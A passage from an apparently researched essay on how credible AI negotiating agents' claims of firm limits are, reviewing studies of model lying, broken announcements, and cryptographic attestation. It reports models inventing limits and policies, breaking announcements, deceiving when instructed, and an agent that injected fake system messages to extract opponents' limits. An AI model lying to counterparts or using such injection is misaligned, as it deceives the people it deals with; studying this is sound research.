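Training seems to have changed the agents' offers more than their words. In one example, an untrained pair and a trained pair each bargained over a bag of salt that the buyer could get elsewhere for $6.17. Both sellers opened with nearly the same pleasantries about a fair price, but the untrained seller asked for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00. The trained pair traded at $6.50. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the trained agents' language stayed bland while their offers moved past the other side's limit. The fall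 in honesty scores is therefore weak evidence that training for profit teaches a model to write "I can't go lower". Training taught this model to ask for more, which a buyer may find just as hard to resist.

### False limits in business-school cases

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had different models negotiate with each other, so that one model's gain could be another's loss. The cases came from negotiation courses for business students, and thirteen models played three of them: a job offer with seven issues to settle, a drug license, and a quote for removing storm debris where only the price was open.

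Another model judged the transcripts against the instructions each side had received. It counted false factual claims as lies, such as a wrong figure for an agent's own limit or an invented rule. Vague phrases such as "budget is tight" did not count. The table shows the number of lies per 100 messages and each model's average share of the gain in the debris case.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, all cases | Lies per 100 messages, debris case | Share of the gain, debris case |
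|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 38 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 36 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 63% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 23 | 40 | 36% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 47 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 30 | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 | 23 | 56% |
| Grok 3 | 16 | 35 | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 53% |
| Grok 3 mini | 6 | 12 | 45% |

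Every model except Gemini 3 Pro lied more often in the debris case than overall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when only the price is negotiable, an agent has few arguments except claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes that the other side can't check.

Many of the quoted lies are false claims of commitment. In one debris negotiation, an o4-mini homeowner with a budget of $17,000 said of an offer of about $9,500, "That's truly my max." The contractor, played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, called $8,875 its "absolute bottom line", although its instructions allowed it to go down to $7,000. If each had believed the other, only prices between those two figures would have seemed possible. Any of them would give the homeowner at least 75 percent of the gain, because it had misstated its limit by more than the contractor had.

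In other cases, the agents invented details that a listener might ask for to test a claim. A Gemini 3 Pro recruiter told a candidate that the company's lawyers prohibited a job rotation in the first year because of tax problems in Connecticut, although its instructions allowed the rotation. It also made up a personnel policy that reserved longer vacations for vice presidents. In the license case, Grok 3 described $15 million as an "absolute cap" on the upfront payment when it had no cap. Asking who imposed a limit may catch a person who is uncomfortable lying, but these models supplied a department and a reason without being asked.

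Zhu and colleagues found a statistically significant link between lying and earnings. A model that told one more lie per message than its opponent took an extra 3.23 percentage points of the gain on average. The effect is tiny, because the most and least deceptive models differed by only about a third of a lie per message, which would be worth about 1 point. In the debris case, the more deceptive models tended to get smaller shares, but the correlation of about −0.35 could easily be chance with only 13 models. GPT-5, the most successful, lied less often than most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied most and got 42 percent.

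Results for a second version of the agents support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues added steps in which each model tracked the other side's aims and planned its next move. In the debris case, GPT-4.1's lies rose from 38 to 62 per 100 messages and its share fell from 52 to 46 percent. GPT-5's lies fell from 29 to 13, and its share fell only from 63 to 60 percent. The opponents had the same extra steps, so the changes in share also reflect the opponents' improvement.

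### Invented alternatives and real ones

A negotiator can support a claim of firmness by inventing an alternative, such as another buyer who has offered more. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looked for invented alternatives in a simulated house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each of four OpenAI models played both sides 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with earlier negotiations between people.

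The researchers used another model to label the tactics in the transcripts, then had people check and regroup the labels. o4-mini invented an alternative 7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 5 percent, compared with 3 percent for people. The differences are small, and the reviewers agreed only moderately with the model's labels. Invented alternatives were more common when the prompts left out details of the house and its neighborhood.

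The same models were poor at protecting their real limits. Sellers often revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. With GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, the typical sale price was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. People usually settled at $230,000.

Real alternatives didn't help these models much either. Some versions gave the seller strong demand for the house and no urgency, while others made the seller desperate to sell in a recession. GPT-4o mini sellers typically got $225,000 in both situations, and GPT-4.1 nano sellers got $235,000 in both. If an agent holds out no more firmly when its position is strong than when it is weak, its opponent can learn little from its firmness.

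Shah and colleagues concluded that better models did not negotiate better, but the four models they tested were all small. Zhu and colleagues found large differences between models in their business-school study. GPT-5 bought a property from students at the end of a negotiation course and took 60 percent of the gain on average in 68 negotiations. In a job negotiation, the students did slightly better than GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results show that GPT-5 can win concessions from people, but the study did not separate the effect of false claims from that of its offers.

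### Opponents that walk away

The largest set of negotiations between agents comes from a competition run at MIT, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The competition recruited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so any differences came from what the participants wrote. Every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job and the price of a chair. The 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in the journal PNAS in June 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

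The ruthless negotiator in that title was an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win by ruthless tactics without caring about fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it reached few deals and struggled to earn much. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" did better. Its author told it to build rapport above all, but also to use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal.

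Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how warm each set of instructions was. Warmer agents reached deals more often but got less from the deals they reached, while more dominant agents got more from theirs. In the lease and job cases, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, warmer agents earned more overall.

This is the same trade-off as with precise asking prices on eBay, where sellers who seemed firm got better offers but fewer sales. It also resembles the version of the claim game in which the listener can leave. The instructions reminded every agent that it could walk away, so a speaker who seemed unwilling to move risked losing the deal. An opponent with no alternative might have put up with much more. The competition doesn't show whether ruthless agents drove the others away by claiming finality, making extreme offers, being rude, or doing all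 three.

Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", got past its opponents' claims about their limits by tricking them into revealing the real ones. It sent a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its "best and final" one, and promised that its opponent would not see the answer. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss used their answers to get better deals. An agent that has revealed its real limit this way can't then bluff about it. The trick may work less well on newer models, since the first account of the competition covered only agents running on GPT-4o mini.

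Walking away is the right response when both sides really are bound to incompatible terms. Zhu and colleagues used such a case as one of several tests to choose 13 models from an initial list of 326. A buyer wanted to buy a family's historic house and redevelop the site, and would accept no restrictions on its use. The family would not sell at any price unless the site stayed residential permanently. No deal was possible, but weaker models often kept haggling over money or tried to hide the buyer's plans. Zhu and colleagues kept only models that reliably walked away, so their results come from models that can recognize a real limit.

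### A final offer by rule

In the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, the rules make some offers final. A seller and a buyer take turns sending messages, up to a fixed total of two, four or six, and whoever sends the last message can only accept or reject. With two messages, the first player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

When the rules allow no further offers, the player who makes the last one is bound by it, and the other side can see this without being told. An agent that writes "this is my final offer" with four messages left has only made a claim, since it can make a better offer in its next message. A study of how models respond to the first kind of offer therefore gives little evidence of how they would respond to the second.

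Even when an offer really is final, models differ in how much they demand. Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome on a scale where an equal split gets 1, a 90 to 10 split gets 0.36, and no deal gets 0. Players knew only whether a profitable deal existed in one version, and knew each other's exact limits in another. With six messages, knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok 4.7's agreements also became much more lopsided. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gain evenly, much as people did when Chlaß and Miettinen gave them the power to commit.

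Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named a single price and couldn't change it. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95 percent of the possible gains when they knew only how the other traders ranked by value or cost. When they knew the exact figures, they asked for more and achieved 64 percent. Grok 4.7 agents fell from 97 to 62 percent. Schelling's buyer and seller, who each mail a binding offer before receiving the other's, risk losing a deal in the same way.

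These experiments include newer models than the studies of lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested nothing later than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Zhu and colleagues stopped at GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither study covers GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Grok 4.7. Lying rates varied so much within model families that the rates of earlier models are a poor basis for guessing the rates of these.

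### Changing only the sentence

None of these studies varied only the claim of firmness. The claim came with a new price in the bread trial, a haggling style in the debris case, and a whole personality in the MIT competition. An experiment could isolate its effect by giving the seller a fixed script and testing the model as the buyer.

The scripted seller would make the same offers in every trial. Its last message would be "My price is $2.30" in one version and "My price is $2.30. I cannot go lower" in another. In a third version, the seller would say "I will not go lower". In a fourth, it would add a neutral remark of similar length, to check whether any extra sentence makes a buyer more agreeable. The buyer would read the message before answering, which was impossible in the bread trial's final round. It could then accept, make a counteroffer or leave.

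Some sellers would have to be truly bound, for example because the trading platform rejected any lower price. The buyer would know the share of bound sellers, and its payoffs would match those in the claim game. If the buyer also knew that every seller sent the same sentence, a rational buyer would start conceding when that share reached the usual 80 percent, with or without the sentence.

Suppose that, without the claim, a model started conceding when the chance that the seller was bound reached 80 percent, and with the claim it started at 60 percent. It would be treating the claim as raising that chance from 60 to 80 percent, which would make sense only if free sellers made the claim about three-eighths as often as bound ones. The gap would therefore measure the model's credulity in terms of probability, which a judge's rating from 0 to 4 can't do. In trials where the buyer didn't know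 how often free sellers made the claim, the gap would show how honest the model expects sellers to be.

Detecting a rise in concessions from 30 to 40 percent would take about 350 independent trials for each version. The trials should cover many products, because repeated runs of one scenario can produce nearly the same conversation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues have published 4,561 bargaining scenarios that would suit this purpose, although they compared models on only ten of them.

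A second experiment would test models as sellers. Half would be bound by the platform's rule and half would be free, and the researchers would count how often each group wrote that it couldn't go lower. The buyer would also refuse once, to see how many free sellers then lowered the price. The difference between the two groups would show how much a buyer should believe the claim. Each model should face several others as well as itself, since some may be much easier to bluff.

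## What changes when the speaker is an AI agent

If the seller who says "I cannot go lower" is a program, the buyer still has to judge how likely the program was to be bound before it spoke, what it would lose by lying, whether a lie would be discovered, and whether it could have proved the claim. Software differs from people on all four points, and some of these differences make the claim more believable while others make it less so.

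### Limits that an operator can change

Most of the bound speakers described so far could have given way, but would have faced a penalty. Software can have a limit that involves no penalty. If a payment system rejects every transfer above $500, an agent that buys through it cannot pay $501, however persuasive the seller is. The person or firm that runs the agent can also limit it by telling it less. If a user would pay $1,000 but tells the agent only about a $500 limit, the agent has no higher figure to hide and can honestly say that it has no authority to go above $500, though the user will miss some deals worth making. A limit that exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions is weaker, since the sellers in the simulated house sale often revealed their limits when told not to.

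A hard limit binds the agent but not its operator. If the buyer resists, the agent will hold out, but the operator may notice the impasse and change the limit. The buyer gains as much from that as from an agent that backs down, so he should estimate the probability that the agent is bound and the operator won't step in. If 95 percent of agents are bound and operators step in 20 percent of the time, that probability is 76 percent. This is below the 80 percent needed to justify conceding, so he should resist. Even if every agent were bound, he should concede only when operators step in less than 20 percent of the time.

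Clients and boards can relent too, but a board has to hear about the impasse and meet, while an operator may only need to edit a setting. But a firm whose agents make ten thousand small purchases a day probably looks at very few of them. "I cannot go higher" is therefore more believable from an unattended agent buying soap than from one negotiating a large contract while its operator watches. An operator would like the other side to think that nobody is watching, so the other side has reason to discount "my operator won't see this" as well.

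### How often models keep their announcements

People's costless claims carried some weight because people were reluctant to lie. The evidence on AI models comes mainly from games in which an agent announces a move and then chooses one. Like the Pittsburgh experiments, these games involve statements about what the speaker plans to do, not claims that the speaker is unable to do otherwise.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players. In one, diners split a bill and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In another, people decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. In a third, someone has to volunteer to take a loss, or everyone suffers a larger one. In the other three, players choose a number from 0 to 5 to decide how many fish to take from a lake that collapses if the group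 takes too many, how much to put into a shared fund, or how hard to work on a project that pays according to the lowest effort in the group.

For each possible combination of announcements, the researchers told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. The models did not write the announcements, and the prompt told them to maximize their payouts. Their moves differed from the announcements assigned to them in 56.6 percent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

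An agent that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance in half of the scenarios with two options and in one-sixth of those with six. Over the six games, it would break 66.7 percent of its announcements, the same rate as GPT-5-mini. On average, the nine models kept 43 percent of their announcements, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance, so the announcements had only a little influence on what they did.

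Qwen3-30B looks like an exception because it never broke an announcement about the shared fund. But it also kept most of its announcements about the joint project when breaking them would have helped it and hurt nobody, so it may simply have repeated the move it was given. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B held back money from the shared fund every time their announcement left them room to.

If a model departs from an announcement it did not make, it has not broken its own word. Vanberg's experiment showed that people, too, feel less bound by other people's promises than by their own.

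The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.1, to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements on a scale from no mention of the announcement to open discussion of deceiving the others. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of cases showed little or no acknowledgment of the broken announcement. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may leave out much of what determines its choice. Still, if a model does not treat a broken announcement as a lie, a listener can't rely on a reluctance to lie to make the model do what it announced.

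### Announcements that models write themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the agents choose their own words. Five copies of one model played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in turn, and then chose its move. After seeing everyone's moves, it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and it received those ratings before the next round. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the first and last rounds, with the average over all ten rounds in brackets.

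| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split bill | 90, 92 (97) | 100, 21 (27) | 96, 98 (98) |
| Bar | 46, 43 (49) | 39, 27 (37) | 100, 99 (99) |
| Fishing | 86, 71 (74) | 95, 41 (54) | 31, 7 (10) |
| Volunteering | 10, 33 (29) | 60, 58 (62) | 98, 70 (66) |
| Shared fund | 97, 5 (26) | 100, 8 (20) | 89, 90 (88) |
| Joint project | 57, 11 (15) | 0, 0 (0) | 72, 10 (25) |

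Every model's honesty varies with the situation. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements about the joint project, where an honest announcement helps everyone, but broke 62 percent of those about volunteering.

Some of the falls in the table reflect a change in what the agents announced. In the split-bill game, Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in nearly every round, but they all announced the cheap one in the first round and mostly announced the expensive one later. GPT-5.2 agents came to keep their word about the shared fund by announcing that they would give almost nothing. Claude agents became more generous as well as more honest. Their payoffs in the last round imply that they gave about two of their five tokens on average.

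Volunteering comes closest of the six to testing firmness, because each player hopes that someone else will give way. In the first round, 98 percent of Llama agents and 60 percent of Claude agents broke their announcements, and every agent received the worst possible payoff. That can happen only if nobody volunteered, so all the broken announcements were promises to volunteer. The agents may have relied on each other's promises while planning to break their own.

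When agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans already described the deviation more than 90 percent of the time. The prompt for the plan had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates of deception outside the conditions they tested.

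People don't always do better. The split bill has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, and Charness's students in Barcelona broke most of their promises in that game.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 40 members of their university play 82 games of conquest on a map, each against three agents. Players could make private deals, such as a promise not to attack, but nothing enforced them. People carried out 65.4 percent of what they agreed to. Agents drawn from a pool of six models carried out 70.2 percent when they played from the same starting positions, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 77.7 percent, significantly more than people. The abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than agents, but only the comparison with Gemini supports that.

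Agents could keep their agreements and still deceive their counterparts. Judging by the agents' private reasoning, the mixed group sent a deceptive message in 20.2 percent of its negotiations, and Gemini did so in 31.2 percent. There is no equivalent figure for people because the researchers couldn't see their private reasoning. Agents told to deceive where necessary won 32.7 percent of games instead of 22.2 percent. An operator can therefore make an agent more willing to deceive by adding an instruction, and may profit from it.

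Messages can also change what agents do without being true. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. One of the games, Snowdrift, was chicken with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Averaged over all the games, agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them.

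Most of that fall came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched choices in almost every round when there were no messages. The other two changed much less. Messages mostly made agents more consistent at cooperating, which in chicken means yielding. The study did not measure whether agents did what their messages announced. For one model, Falcon 3, unrelated filler text steadied choices about as much as a real message did. An agent's predictability after it has spoken therefore does not show that it meant what it said.

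### Testing copies and keeping records

A listener can't put a human negotiator through the same bargain 30 times, because she would remember the earlier rounds, but he can do this with copies of a model. If he starts with a 30 percent probability that the speaker is bound, he should concede only if at most 10.7 percent of speakers who are not bound falsely claim to be. If he presses 27 fresh copies that he has left free to back down, and none falsely claims to be bound, he can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that limit.

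The result applies only to the situation tested. Someone who had watched Claude Opus 4.6 keep 1,000 announcements about a joint project would have badly misjudged how it would act when it was time to volunteer. The listener also doesn't know the operator's instructions, and O'Neill's experiment showed that an instruction to deceive can make a difference. A model that can tell a test from an actual deal may act differently in each.

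A speaker who knows which model the buyer uses can also test a hundred versions of "I cannot go lower" on copies of that model and send the one that works best. Testing in bulk therefore helps whichever side knows more about the other's model and instructions.

Exposure also matters less if the record doesn't attach to whoever decides to bluff. A record could belong to the model, to one running instance of it, or to the operator. An instance's record may end with the conversation. A model's record lasts longer, but many operators share it. Suppose a hundred operators use one model, and listeners stop believing it once they catch any of them bluffing. If listeners have a 1 percent chance of catching each of the other 99 in any round, the model's reputation has only a 37 percent chance of surviving the round. With the earlier figures for a speaker who is bound 30 percent of the time, an operator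 then loses about 0.75 from exposure instead of 13.5. Since a successful bluff gains 4, the operator does better by bluffing even if exposure is certain to follow.

An operator's own record gives it a much stronger incentive not to bluff. If it runs ten copies of an agent at once under its own name, and listeners who catch one bluff stop believing all ten, it loses ten times as much from exposure as a single negotiator would. A 3 percent chance of exposure would then be enough to keep it honest. But this holds only if the operator can't easily return under another name, and resets and new accounts make that easy.

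Cryptographic signatures solve part of the problem. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard through which agents find each other and exchange messages, now includes signed "Agent Cards" to prevent one agent from impersonating another. A signature ties a claim to a name, but it doesn't prevent the owner of that name from registering another one.

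### Listeners that go on trusting

A record deters bluffing only if listeners act on it, and some models don't. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents, each running on a different model, play five rounds of a stag hunt. Hunting stag earned each agent 10 points if all four did it and nothing otherwise. A lone hare hunter earned 3. The researchers scripted one agent to say "stag" and hunt hare every time, so the experiment tested only how the other agents responded to bluffing.

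In the first round, the other agents chose stag 98 percent of the time. After seeing the liar's move, they chose it 43 percent of the time in the second round and 38 percent in the fifth. Hunting stag makes sense only if there is at least a 30 percent chance that all the others will too, and the liar's record gave no reason to expect that. In the main experiment, the Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while the Qwen and Llama agents mostly kept trying to cooperate and averaged 0.45. A liar that kept its word half the time did subtler damage. The others still chose stag 48 percent of the time in the fifth round, and the liar earned slightly more than they did.

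Agents could also become suspicious with no liar present. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that they could see only their neighbors' messages, all four hunted stag in 5 percent of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four hunted stag in every round. The second version also left out the number of players, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that telling agents about limits on communication can affect their trust more than the messages they receive.

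When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in the split-bill game, the less cooperative models gained. One Llama agent playing with four copies of GPT-5.2 had an average payoff of 0.82 a round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.02 and the others averaged 2.62. These payoffs imply that the others ordered the expensive dish throughout, while the Llama agent ordered the cheap one about 31 percent of the time in the first group and 52 percent in the second. The gaps lasted all ten rounds, even though the Llama agent could see after every round what the others had done.

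Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as a way to coordinate, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. That explanation doesn't fully fit how Llama agents behaved with each other, since they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Either way, an operator who knows the other side uses such a model has less reason to fear exposure.

### What a counterpart could inspect

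An AI agent could offer proof that a person can't, because the other side can in principle examine the program that makes the decision. How much they can learn from it depends on where the limit is. A line of code that rejects any price below $2.30 is easy to read. The language model that writes the messages consists of billions of numbers, and a buyer couldn't tell from reading them whether the model would accept less. He would have to run it and see. The easiest commitment to prove is therefore one enforced outside the model, where the model can't override it.

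Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that reading code is of limited use when a counterpart can't inspect all of it, or when the code's owner can change it afterwards. Trusted execution environments address the second problem by running code in a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. They also provide remote attestation, cryptographic evidence that particular code is running inside. Schlegel and Sun report that this kind of protection slows AI work on one generation of Nvidia chips by no more than 7 percent, so it could be practical for ordinary negotiations.

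Researchers have shown that attackers can extract secrets from such environments, for example by timing a processor's use of its memory. Imperfect protection can still be useful, though. With a prior of 30 percent, a listener should concede to attested claims as long as no more than 10.7 percent of free speakers can forge the evidence.

The larger gap is that attestation covers one copy of a program on one machine. It can show that this seller will never accept less than $2.30, but the operator may be running another seller with a lower limit, or may restart this one tomorrow with a new limit. Schelling's house buyer had the same difficulty ruling out a second contract. An operator could close most of the gap by giving the attested program sole control of the goods or the money, so that no other copy could complete the sale. The operator would then have given up the power to retreat, and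 would lose the deal if the limit was too ambitious.

Protected hardware could also help speakers who can't prove a commitment without revealing too much. Schlegel and Sun study agents that can commit to forgetting what they have learned, so one side could show the other a secret and be sure that the other would not keep it. A buyer's agent might read the seller's full instructions inside the protected area, confirm that they forbid any price below $2.30, and then forget the rest. The method works only if there is no hidden copy of what the agent read.

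An AI agent's ability to prove that it has forgotten something could weaken threats based on holding out. In Abreu and Gul's model, a long delay makes a bargainer seem stubborn because both sides remember how long it has lasted. Schlegel and Sun suggest that agents that provably forget past offers could not build this reputation, so they might agree sooner.

Rules on a shared platform are a third kind of evidence. Albayaydh and Zhao note that the Agent2Agent protocol and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, carry messages without checking whether a negotiation is efficient or hard to manipulate. They propose a layer of software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it. A platform could use such a layer to make "final offer" a special type of message and block any better offer the same agent sends afterward,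 so that sending the message would create the commitment. The operator could still reopen the deal elsewhere.

But rules about offers don't make agents truthful. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran 30 auctions with each of two models, in which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so every time, while the other usually came close but bid the exact value only 3.3 percent of the time.

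The other side can use a log of the limits in force to detect every bluff about those limits, if it sees the log after the deal and the operator can't edit it. That would matter most for a speaker who is seldom bound, because such a speaker does better by being honest only if nearly all their bluffs are detected. The log can't prove what the limits will be later, since the operator may change a limit a minute after recording it.

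### Less belief than a person, or more

The argument for believing AI agents less than people is strongest when an agent makes an unsupported claim for an unknown operator. The operator may be able to change the limit, have told the agent to deceive, or have only just opened the account. The announcement studies also give little reason to expect the agent to have a built-in reluctance to break its word.

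The practical effect may be small, because people's bare claims aren't very credible either. If half of all free speakers refuse to lie, which is about the middle of the estimates from experiments on people, a listener in the claim game should concede once his prior that the speaker is committed reaches 67 percent. If none refuse, he should concede at 80 percent. He should therefore treat a person and a completely unscrupulous agent differently only when his prior lies between those figures, in which case he should concede to the person and resist the agent.

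The studies don't establish that agents are completely unscrupulous, and none compared people and models making the same claim of inability. The results also depend heavily on the game and the instructions, so a single discount for all AI speakers would be wrong in many cases.

The argument for believing agents more than people depends on arrangements that most negotiations don't yet include. A person can sign a contract or put money in escrow, but few would hire a lawyer to prove their price limit on a small purchase. Routine attestation could make such proof nearly free, and the claims of an attested agent with sole control of the goods would then deserve more belief than almost any person's word. Agents without proof would lose credibility, even with listeners who would once have believed them.

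Both sides would also be able to make believable commitments easily. If a buyer's agent proves that it cannot pay more than $2.00 and a seller's agent proves that it cannot accept less than $2.30, each can rightly believe the other, and no sale happens. Operators could avoid some of these failures with the kind of conditional rules DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, in which each program's limit depends on the other's. Those rules have to be in place before either agent binds itself to a fixed figure.
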